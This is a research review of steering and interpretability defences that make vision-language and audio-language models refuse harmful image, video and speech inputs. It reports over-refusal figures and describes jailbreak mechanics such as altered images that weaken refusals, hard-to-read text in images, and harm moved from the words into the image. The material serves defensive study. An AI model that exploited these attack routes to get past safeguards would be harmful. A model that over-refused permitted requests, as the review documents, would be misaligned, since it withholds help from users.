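Much of this success comes from the probe. Without the feedback step, a probe trained on the same examples identified 97 to 99.8 percent of the harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench, almost as many as SASA. Feedback helped more on VLGuard, where it raised LLaVA's accuracy from 59 to 94 percent, and it reduced false alarms on one of the ability tests. The training examples came from the same datasets as the test questions, which inflates the scores of both versions. The choice of layer also mattered less than the theory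 implies. In LLaVA, sending the middle activation forward to a later layer gave 95.7 percent accuracy overall, compared with 98.5 percent for the recommended earlier layer.

In both accounts, a model can contain more information about danger than its answer reveals, but the loss happens at different points. Wang and colleagues argue that the safety check happens before the model understands the input. In the three-stage account, the verdict reaches the last token well past the middle of the network, and when the model misses a hazard, the signal for it has already weakened in the text after the image. The two accounts may be compatible, since early heads could gather information that a later decision needs. Disabling a head shows that the model relies on it, but not that the decision happens there. The studies also used different tasks, since one tested openly harmful requests and the other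 tested innocent questions about dangerous situations.

A probe on the last token works if the evidence of harm reaches that token. On SSU-Bench it often does not, and a probe that Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues trained there largely reproduced the model's own mistakes. SASA might therefore miss many of the same hazards, while boosting attention to the image at least acts before the information is lost.

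### Overload as an explanation

Song, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* that hard-to-decode images weaken refusals, perhaps because decoding competes with safety checking. As a remedy, they prompt the model to do the two tasks in sequence, first transcribing the text in the image, then assessing whether the transcription is harmful and refusing if it is.

In Qwen3-VL 235B, this prompt reduced the harmful-response rate on such images from about 67 to 4 percent. With the prompt, three models, including GPT-4.1, refused none of 300 harmless questions about documents and answered them more accurately than without it. Those questions were not chosen to sound dangerous, so they are a mild test of over-refusal. The prompt also roughly doubled the length of the output, which could be a problem for services that must respond quickly.

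The remedy is useful whether or not the explanation is right. Song and colleagues compared a direct question with the complete procedure, so the explicit safety check may have produced much of the benefit without the transcription. They ruled out a simple shortage of visual tokens as the cause, because the harmful-response rate stayed about as high when they added blank space to the images until they produced as many tokens as clear ones. They also found that signs of harm appeared in deeper layers when the text was hard to read. That could happen without any competition for resources if the model just needs more layers to recognize the text.

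Transcription is also less likely to help when the danger comes from the scene an image shows rather than from text in the image. On the text pairs in SSU-Bench, replacing the image with a written caption left the number of correct verdicts the same or slightly lower in all three models.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Side Effects of Being Smart*, looked for overload in attention itself. Their benchmark has 2,676 tasks with two to four images each, in which the harm becomes apparent only when the model relates the images to one another. They measured how widely each head spreads its attention by its entropy:

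entropy = −(*w*₁ log₂ *w*₁ + *w*₂ log₂ *w*₂ + …)

The *w*s are the head's attention weights. Four equal weights of 0.25 give an entropy of 2, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.24. In four models, attention was on average more concentrated during unsafe answers than during safe ones. In the two models that reason before answering, the difference appeared mainly early in the output. Differences in answer length did not explain the result, and the researchers found no clear pattern with single images. They suggest that the models concentrate on solving the puzzle and neglect safety.

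They describe this evidence as correlational, and the comparison group makes it hard to interpret. Fewer than 5 percent of the "safe" answers from these four models were refusals. Nearly all the rest were evasive or showed that the model had misunderstood the task. A model probably has to concentrate on particular parts of the images to work out a detailed answer, but not to give a vague one. The low entropy could therefore be a sign that the model is solving the task, with no effect on safety checking.

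Neither result proves that decoding, reasoning and safety checking share a limited resource. Each attention head has its own weights, so concentration in one head does not directly reduce another's capacity. A blank image also needs almost no decoding, yet it made several models refuse less and others refuse more. A stronger test would vary the difficulty of an unrelated visual task while keeping the harmful request equally clear, then check whether the measured harm signal and refusals both fall as the task gets harder.

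### Why random heads matter

Attention heads need random controls as much as steering directions do, as Kadir and Sonntag (2026) showed on Qwen3-VL 8B in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* They ranked heads using 12 versions of a common procedure, which scores each head by how much attention it gives to the relevant part of an image, and took the top 100 from each version.

One test forced the selected heads to attend to one picture in a grid of four. If the heads control what the model attends to, directing them to the correct picture should make the correct answer more likely than directing them to a wrong one. None of the 12 selected sets passed convincingly when compared with random sets of heads from the same layers. Scores for individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, where zero means no effect, so almost any selection could have seemed successful if compared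 with a single weak random set.

The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If *b* of *R* random sets do at least as well as the selected one, the corresponding *p*-value is

*p* = (*b* + 1) / (*R* + 1)

The lowest possible *p* is 0.5 with one random set, 0.048 with 20, and 0.004 with 250, however strong the result for the selected heads.

The other test stopped the heads from attending to the image at all. Blocking two of the selected sets, chosen by how strongly the words of a question such as "Find the truck" attended to the image, lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 0.12 more than when the image was irrelevant. The average for 250 random sets was close to zero, and none matched either selection. The model thus relies on these heads, although forcing them to attend elsewhere steers it no better than forcing random ones. Kadir and Sonntag redirected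 attention with an extremely strong push, as earlier work had done, and a small trial suggests that a weaker one might separate some selections from random heads.

Their tasks involved recognising objects rather than judging safety, but the same controls apply to safety heads. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues compared their 20 most important heads with random heads from the same layers. On image pairs, blocking the selected heads removed 13 to 65 percent of the difference between verdicts, while blocking random heads removed 2 to 12 percent on average. Wang and colleagues report no such comparison for the five heads that weakened refusal when disabled. Disabling many random sets of five heads from the same early layers, on the same requests, would show whether refusal depends on those five in particular or weakens when any five heads there are disabled.

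## Applying the interventions to images and other modalities

Harmful images, recordings and videos are harder to collect than harmful text requests, and sorting them exposes people to disturbing material. Engineers therefore have good reason to reuse as much of a working text intervention as possible. They can keep the direction found in text, use the same method to estimate a new direction from images, or correct the activations for inputs with images so that they more closely resemble those for plain text.

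On SSU-Bench, the directions for text evidence and image evidence nearly coincided, which suggests that a direction found in one modality can be reused in the other. But that benchmark measured safety verdicts on innocent questions, and a refusal direction might behave differently.

### Keeping the direction from text

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether a refusal direction from text also works on images. From 100 harmful and 100 harmless written instructions, they kept the harmful ones that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered, and computed the direction by difference-in-means. They then asked three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to describe safe and unsafe images while amplifying each activation's component along that direction. In most layers, the direction worked on images, in that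 the models refused to describe unsafe images more often than safe ones. But at layer 10, Gemma 3 4B refused to describe 96 percent of the safe images.

The cause was an offset that both safe and unsafe images added to the activations, moving them towards refusal. Suppose harmless written requests score −2 on the direction, harmful ones score 2, and attaching any image adds 5. A safe image then scores 3 and an unsafe one 7, so a rule that amplifies positive scores pushes both towards refusal. Subtracting 5 restores the original scores.

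To estimate the offset, D'Incà and colleagues average the model's activations over 128 randomly coloured images, which show nothing safe or unsafe. Eight images gave nearly the same results. Their method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), subtracts this average *m* before reading the refusal score:

*u* = *h* − *m*

*h*′ = *h* + *d* *r* if *u* · *r* > 0, and *h*′ = *h* otherwise

Here *r* is the refusal direction from text, and *d* is the distance from *u* to the nearer of two average activations, one for written requests that the model refused and one for those it answered. The published formula multiplies *r* by the refusal score and later divides by it, so the size of the score cancels out and only its sign matters, which makes MARS a gate with a threshold of zero. It acts at one layer, on every token of the prompt and the first token of the answer.

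The choice of layer needs no harmful images either. MARS favours layers where a second set of written requests gives a similar direction, where harmful and harmless requests lie closest to the right reference points, and where harmless requests fall well short of the midpoint. The table shows how often five models refused to describe images, along with their accuracy on MMMU, a test of questions about images from many academic subjects:

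| Percent, before → after MARS | Safe images refused | Unsafe images refused | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 → 1.3 | 18.2 → 43.3 | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 → 7.3 | 0.2 → 68.1 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5 → 10.3 | 11.2 → 70.4 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 → 2.2 | 14.2 → 78.5 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 → 0.6 | 22.9 → 51.1 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

Subtracting the offset accounted for most of the improvement in some models. Without it, Molmo2 refused 99 percent of safe images and InternVL 3.5 refused 64 percent. AdaSteer, an existing steering method that also learns from text but does not make this correction, raised refusals of unsafe images by less than 5 percentage points in every model. SASA, which uses a probe trained on images, did not transfer reliably to these images. With SASA, Gemma 3 refused 71 percent of safe images, and Qwen3-VL refused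 only 20 percent of unsafe ones.

D'Incà and colleagues describe the side effect in Qwen3.5 as modest over-refusal, but the model lost a quarter of its accuracy on MMMU. Its refusals of safe images hardly rose, so a test made up only of image descriptions would have missed the problem. The ablations also do not test a random direction.

A content moderator or a blind user may need a description of an unsafe image, so refusing to give one is sometimes wrong. HADES, which pairs harmful images with related requests, is a better test of safety. When the request sounded neutral and the harm was in the image, the five models refused between 17 and 65 percent of the time without MARS, and between 59 and more than 99 percent with it.

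Without MARS, the same models refused 77 to 97 percent of the time when the request's text was openly harmful. Protection can therefore weaken greatly when the same intent moves from the text to the image, and a test that divides the intent between them in only one way may overstate that protection.

The text direction also worked on videos. With unsafe videos and harmless-sounding prompts, MARS raised the refusal rate from 29 to 88 percent in Qwen3-VL, from 26 to 78 percent in Qwen3.5 and from 29 to 69 percent in Molmo2. The rate in InternVL 3.5 rose only from 5 to 12 percent. The study gives no refusal rates for harmless videos, so these figures could include some over-refusal.

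Even a model that refuses few harmful text instructions can have a usable refusal direction. LLaVA-1.5 13B refused only 33 of the 100 harmful instructions, but a direction based on those 33 refusals raised its refusal rate on unsafe images by 28 percentage points.

A model can also refuse a question about an image for reasons unrelated to harm, for example when the image does not show the detail in question. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* builds its direction by comparing harmless questions that the model answered with those it declined because the image did not show enough to answer them. Counting stock refusal phrases would not distinguish these refusals from refusals based on harm.

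### Estimating a new direction from images

Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, argue that vectors from text may fail in vision-language models because images and text produce different activations. Their method, ASTRA, builds a vector from 16 images that someone has altered to weaken a model's refusals. The alterations do not affect every visual token equally, so the researchers first look for the tokens that matter most. They hide random subsets of the tokens, record how likely the model is to begin its answer by agreeing, and fit a linear model that estimates each token's contribution. The steering vector is then

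*v* = average of (*h* with the whole image − *h* with the most influential tokens hidden)

This vector points towards harmful answers, so ASTRA subtracts it while the model writes:

*h*′ = *h* − *α* ‖*h*‖ max(0, cos(*h* − *m*, *v*)) *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here cos is the cosine similarity, *α* is the strength and *m* is the average activation over many ordinary inputs with images. If *h* − *m* has no positive component along *v*, the activation stays the same.

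Subtracting *m* matters because activations cluster far from zero. Suppose *m* is (8, 6), *v* is (1, 0), a harmless input gives (7, 6) and a harmful one gives (11, 10). The raw activations have nearly the same cosine similarity to *v*, 0.76 and 0.74. After subtraction they become (−1, 0) and (3, 4), with similarities of −1 and 0.6. ASTRA then leaves the harmless activation unchanged and steers the harmful one. MARS subtracts an average for the same reason, but computes it from images without content.

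*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies AlphaSteer's formula to activations from images. Its method, NullSteer, finds the null space from harmless inputs with images, so that it does not steer the model on those inputs.

This guarantee covers only activations like those in the sample. Zhu and colleagues found that scores on ordinary tasks stopped improving once they used about eight harmless activations to find the null space. Eight activations can span at most eight of the thousands of directions in the model, so the mathematics alone does not explain why other harmless inputs stay safe, and the evidence that they do has to come from experiments.

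One term in the published method also seems to have the wrong sign. It should suppress directions associated with the altered images, but as written it moves the update towards them. The error may be only in the paper's text. The term has little effect, as leaving it out raised the harmful-response rate in one test only from 7.3 to 8.4 percent.

Zhu and colleagues compared NullSteer with ASTRA and with a fixed refusal vector from text. The test used 110 written prompts and images with four degrees of alteration, so each cell gives the range of harmful-response rates:

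| Percent harmful | Undefended | Refusal vector from text | ASTRA | NullSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 45–54 | 16–23 | 9–15 | 7–14 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 67–76 | 22–53 | 5–18 | 4–16 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 52–56 | 19–25 | 5–14 | 3–11 |

ASTRA and NullSteer clearly did better than the text vector, but the text vector also lacked the subtraction of an average and the conditional push, so the result does not show that images are a better source for a direction. A text vector with both added would be close to MARS, which none of these comparisons include. NullSteer beat ASTRA by 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points, which is small for a test of this size.

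Both methods mostly preserved ordinary abilities. On MM-Vet, a set of open questions about images, the scores were as follows:

| MM-Vet score | Undefended | ASTRA | NullSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 19.4 | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 49.1 | 48.7 | 49.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 32.6 | 30.6 | 31.2 |

With NullSteer, no score on MMBench, a multiple-choice test, fell by more than 0.1 points, and scores on the safe XSTest questions stayed the same or rose slightly. NullSteer added less than 1 percent to the time per token. Protection was weaker when the attacker knew how the defence worked. In that case, on MiniGPT-4 at one level of alteration, NullSteer lowered the harmful-response rate from 49 to 19 percent. The rate with NullSteer in the ordinary test was 14 percent.

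These results provide little evidence about unaltered images. Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, tested ASTRA on LLaVA-1.5 7B with several kinds of input. It reduced harmful responses from 43 to 17 percent on altered images, but only from 47 to 42 percent on SPA-VL, a set of harmful questions about images. A direction estimated from one kind of harmful image may work mainly on that kind. In LLaVA-OneVision 7B, ASTRA also lowered the MM-Vet score from 53 to 37. Park and colleagues tuned ASTRA themselves and chose a strong setting for that model, so a weaker setting might have lowered the score less.

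### Moving image inputs back towards text

Another approach is to undo the image's effect on the activations. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, ACL 2025) first tests models on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful written requests paired with harmless images. LLaVA-1.5 7B gave unsafe answers to 62 percent of the requests with their images and 2 percent without them. With a blank image, it still gave unsafe answers to 57 percent, so the content of the image was not the main problem.

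In two-dimensional plots of the final layer, inputs with images formed a separate group from text alone. Liu and colleagues reason that the language model learned to refuse on activations of the second kind and that the image moves the request away from them. Their correction, Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM), is

*h*′ = *h*(request, image) + *α* [*h*(request) − *h*(request, meaningless image)]

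The part in brackets estimates the change needed to get from an input with an image back to text. Suppose a request has a refusal score of 6 as text, 2 with a meaningless image and 3 with the real image. With *α* at 1, the correction adds 6 − 2 = 4 to the real image's score of 3, giving 7. The corrected score keeps the 1 point that the real image added compared with the meaningless one. A later formula in the paper subtracts the bracketed part instead, which contradicts the derivation and would move the activation further from text.

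One version of CMRM computes the bracketed part separately for each request, which means processing the request again without its image and again with a meaningless one. A cheaper version uses the main direction of variation in these differences across a whole dataset. Both correct the last token at every layer. The results on VLSafe give the percentage of unsafe answers:

| Model | Text alone | With image | One correction for all | Correction for each request |
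|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 1.9 | 61.5 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.7 | 31.8 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| ShareGPT4V 7B | 4.1 | 57.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

CMRM thus restored most of the safety the models had shown in text. On a second test set, which pairs written jailbreaks with related photographs, it reduced unsafe answers in LLaVA-1.5 7B from 22 percent to 8 or 5 percent, depending on the version of CMRM. Accuracy on ScienceQA, which contains school science questions, fell by at most 2.1 points, and ratings of ordinary answers about images fell by at most 2.2. Training LLaVA-1.5 7B on a safety dataset that includes images worked slightly better, leaving between 0.2 and 2 percent of VLSafe answers unsafe, but this training requires such a dataset.

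CMRM had to correct nearly all the layers. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, 4 percent of answers were unsafe when Liu and colleagues corrected all 32 layers, and 17 percent when they corrected only layers 5 to 24. With MARS, by contrast, steering every layer left Gemma 3 and Molmo2 refusing almost nothing and lowered their scores on ordinary questions. The difference would make sense if CMRM returns each layer's activations to the values they normally have for text, while repeated pushes towards refusal move them outside their usual range.

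In both test sets, the harmful content is in the text. If a request such as "How do I make this?" comes with a picture of a bomb, the text alone is harmless, so moving the activation towards text does not restore any evidence of harm. CMRM may still help by making the model more cautious in general, but these experiments do not test that.

The direction of the shift also depends on the model. A blank image made the model stricter in ten of the 22 settings described earlier, and in those settings CMRM would probably reduce refusals. That could be useful against over-refusal, but it would weaken the protection an engineer might be trying to strengthen. A quick test of refusals with and without a blank image, run before applying the correction, would show the direction of the shift.

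### Putting the danger into words

Park and colleagues addressed requests in which only the image reveals the harm. They showed LLaVA-1.5 7B pictures of 100 harmless objects, such as chairs, and 100 dangerous ones, such as firearms. They always asked how to make the item in the image, so any difference in the activations had to come from the picture.

The model's text tokens paid little attention to the object, and the activations for the two groups overlapped heavily. To measure the overlap, the researchers used the Fisher discriminant ratio, which for a single number is

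separation = (difference between the group averages)² / (sum of the group variances)

If the averages are 2 and 4 and each group has a variance of 1, the separation is 4/2, or 2. If each variance is 4, the separation falls to 0.5 because the groups overlap more, even though the averages are just as far apart.

A safety prompt alone did not improve the separation or the attention to the object. A one-sentence description of the image improved both, and adding a safety prompt then increased the separation further. Using the description without the image gave less separation than using both. The same pattern appeared with harmful and harmless instructions written inside images.

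Park and colleagues conclude that the description works by drawing attention to the dangerous region. The result with the image removed supports this, because it shows that the image contributes something the description does not. But the description also includes words for the danger, and the models learned to refuse such words, so the words themselves could explain the effect. The researchers measured attention without changing it directly, and they averaged only the three heads with the strongest attention to the image. Boosting attention to the same region without a description, as in the SSU-Bench experiments, would distinguish between the two explanations.

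Multimodal Risk-Adaptive Steering (MoRAS) uses a description of the image to estimate how risky a request is. First, the model writes one sentence about anything in the image that matters for safety, including any visible text. MoRAS then gives the model a safety prompt, the description and the original request with its image, and lets it generate only three tokens.

To judge whether those three tokens look like the start of a refusal, MoRAS compares the model's word probabilities with a reference. The reference comes from the model's average activations at the beginning of its answers to 50 harmful written requests. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the lists of probabilities for the three tokens and *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ are the reference lists, then

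*S* = cosine similarity of (*p*₁ + 0.3*p*₂ + 0.09*p*₃) and (*q*₁ + 0.3*q*₂ + 0.09*q*₃)

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* (*S* − *b*)))

The first token counts most because it usually shows whether the model will refuse. A set of 100 calibration examples determines *a* and *b*, which are about 16 and 0.71 for LLaVA-1.5 7B. With these values, a similarity of 0.9 gives a risk of 0.95, and a similarity of 0.5 gives a risk of 0.03.

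Finally, the model answers the original request without the safety prompt or the description. For the first three tokens, MoRAS changes the last layer's activation to

*h*′ = *h* + risk × (*μ* − *h*)

where *μ* is the average refusal activation for that token. At a risk of 0.03, the activation moves only 3 percent of the way to a refusal. At a risk of 1 it becomes *μ*, so MoRAS simply replaces the start of the answer with a typical refusal. In this respect it resembles SafeKeep, which writes the first words of a refusal for the model to continue.

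The researchers tested five models on five sets of harmful inputs, including SPA-VL, harmful text inside images and altered images. The harmful-response rates below are simple averages over the five sets:

| Model | Percent harmful: undefended / ASTRA / MoRAS | MM-Vet: undefended / ASTRA / MoRAS |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 48 / 29 / 7 | 30.5 / 29.0 / 30.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 45 / 27 / 4 | 35.6 / 34.8 / 35.1 |
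| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 23 / 13 / 1 | 52.8 / 37.1 / 50.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 26 / 14 / 1 | 48.7 / 40.1 / 46.9 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5 | 21 / 15 / 4 | 50.1 / 47.8 / 49.8 |

Park and colleagues' headline result for LLaVA-1.5 7B is that MoRAS reduces attack success by an average of 19.4 percent compared with earlier defences. The figure appears to be in percentage points. Over the five sets, attack success averages 24.7 percent for the six earlier defences and 6.7 percent for MoRAS, a difference of 18.0 points, or a relative reduction of 73 percent. Leaving out two of the six defences gives exactly 19.4 points, but Park and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the figure. Compared with the undefended model, MoRAS reduces attack success by about 42 points.

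Much of the protection comes from the first step. With only the description and the safety prompt, harmful responses in LLaVA-1.5 7B fell to 7.1 percent on SPA-VL and 2.8 percent on harmful text inside images. With the full method, the rates were 7.6 and 2.8 percent. The steering mainly preserves the quality of ordinary answers, because it keeps the safety prompt out of the final request. The MM-Vet score was 28.6 with the first step alone and 30.5 with the full method. A developer who cannot access activations could get most of the benefit from prompting alone.

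Scaling the push by risk matters because applying the same strength to every request lowered the MM-Vet score to 23.9 at a strength of 0.5 and to 6.2 at 0.75. With the strength scaled by risk, LLaVA-1.5 7B refused 7 percent of the safe XSTest questions, up from 4 percent when undefended, and 28 percent of a harder set of harmless requests, up from 23 percent. These tests use written questions, so they do not measure how often MoRAS would mistake a toy gun in an image for a real one.

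MoRAS needs 1.35 minutes of preparation on one powerful graphics processor. ASTRA needs about 472 minutes, almost all of it spent making altered images, and AutoSteer, another steering method, needs about 36. The paper's average preparation speedup of 126.6 times therefore depends mostly on ASTRA. When running, MoRAS was 1.6 times as fast as the earlier defences on average, though slower than the undefended model and ASTRA. It has to generate a description of about 22 tokens and three test tokens before LLaVA-1.5 7B can start its answer. These are few compared with the roughly 200 tokens of an ordinary answer, but the user has to wait for them each time.

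### Speech

Audio-language models process recordings much as vision-language models process images. An encoder turns the sound into vectors, and the language model reads them along with the text tokens. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering also works on speech. They converted harmful written questions to speech and had a language model rewrite each question as a harmless one with similar wording. For example, "How can I make a fake bank statement?" became a question about obtaining an official one.

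The first vectors were built from the speech itself. One pointed from the average for harmful recordings to the average for harmless ones. The other pointed from harmful recordings the model had answered toward those it had refused. Adding either vector to Qwen2-Audio or Kimi-Audio made harmful responses more common.

Lin and colleagues plotted Qwen2-Audio's activations in two dimensions. The activations for harmful and harmless text overlapped in the early layers and separated later, while those for harmful and harmless speech were separate in every layer. They conclude that harmful and harmless speech share no region through which steering could move a request from one group to the other.

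The first vector's problem is simpler: it has the wrong sign. Adding it makes harmful speech look more like harmless speech, whereas Arditi and colleagues induced refusal in their text experiments by pushing in the opposite direction. The second vector points towards refusal, so its failure is better evidence that directions derived from speech are unreliable.

Lin and colleagues' own method, SARSteer, derives the refusal vector from written refusal prompts. It then uses the same kind of projection as SKOP to remove the part of the vector that lies along the main directions of variation in harmless examples. They report that SARSteer refuses harmful speech more often while still answering harmless requests. The remaining vector still shifts activations on harmless inputs, whereas NullSteer's projection is meant to eliminate that shift.

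They also tried two safety prompts from earlier work on images. The percentages are for Qwen2-Audio:

| | Harmful speech refused | Matched harmless speech refused | Refusal gap | Ordinary audio tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 62.0 | 21.6 | 40 | 1.2 |
| AdaShield | 75.6 | 36.0 | 40 | 2.8 |
| FSD | 90.0 | 63.6 | 26 | 2.6 |

The AdaShield and FSD prompts both seem to cause little loss of performance on ordinary audio tasks. On matched recordings of harmful and harmless requests, however, AdaShield made the model refuse more of both, and FSD made it worse at telling them apart. Matched harmless requests are therefore as important for testing speech as for testing text, and general benchmarks cannot replace them.

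### Carrying a text intervention to a new modality

The following procedure is an inference from these studies, none of which tested it as a whole:

1. Put the same harmful and harmless requests to the model as text, then with the new input. Use several versions of each request, with the harm entirely in the words, entirely in the image or recording, or divided between them. If refusals fall even when the harm is in the words and the image is blank, a correction such as CMRM is worth trying. If they fall only when the harm leaves the text, the model needs more information from the new input.
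2. Ask the model to describe or transcribe the input and then judge the request. This needs no access to activations, and in MoRAS it provided most of the protection. If it works well enough, steering may be unnecessary.
3. Average the activations over inputs without content, such as coloured images or recordings of background noise, and subtract the average. Then check whether the direction from text separates harmful inputs from harmless ones. If it does, use it with a gate.
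4. If it does not, estimate a new direction from closely matched pairs in the new modality. Check its sign by adding it to harmless inputs, since a refusal direction should make the model refuse them. Keep some kinds of harmful input out of the estimation and use them for testing.
5. Run the full test plan again in the new modality, because a threshold or strength chosen on text may not suit it.

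Some systems act on visual input and produce no refusals to count. For a model that drives a car, the engineer would have to measure something else, such as how often it slows down for real hazards and how often it brakes when there are none. Unnecessary braking would be the equivalent of over-refusal, and on a motorway it could itself be dangerous.
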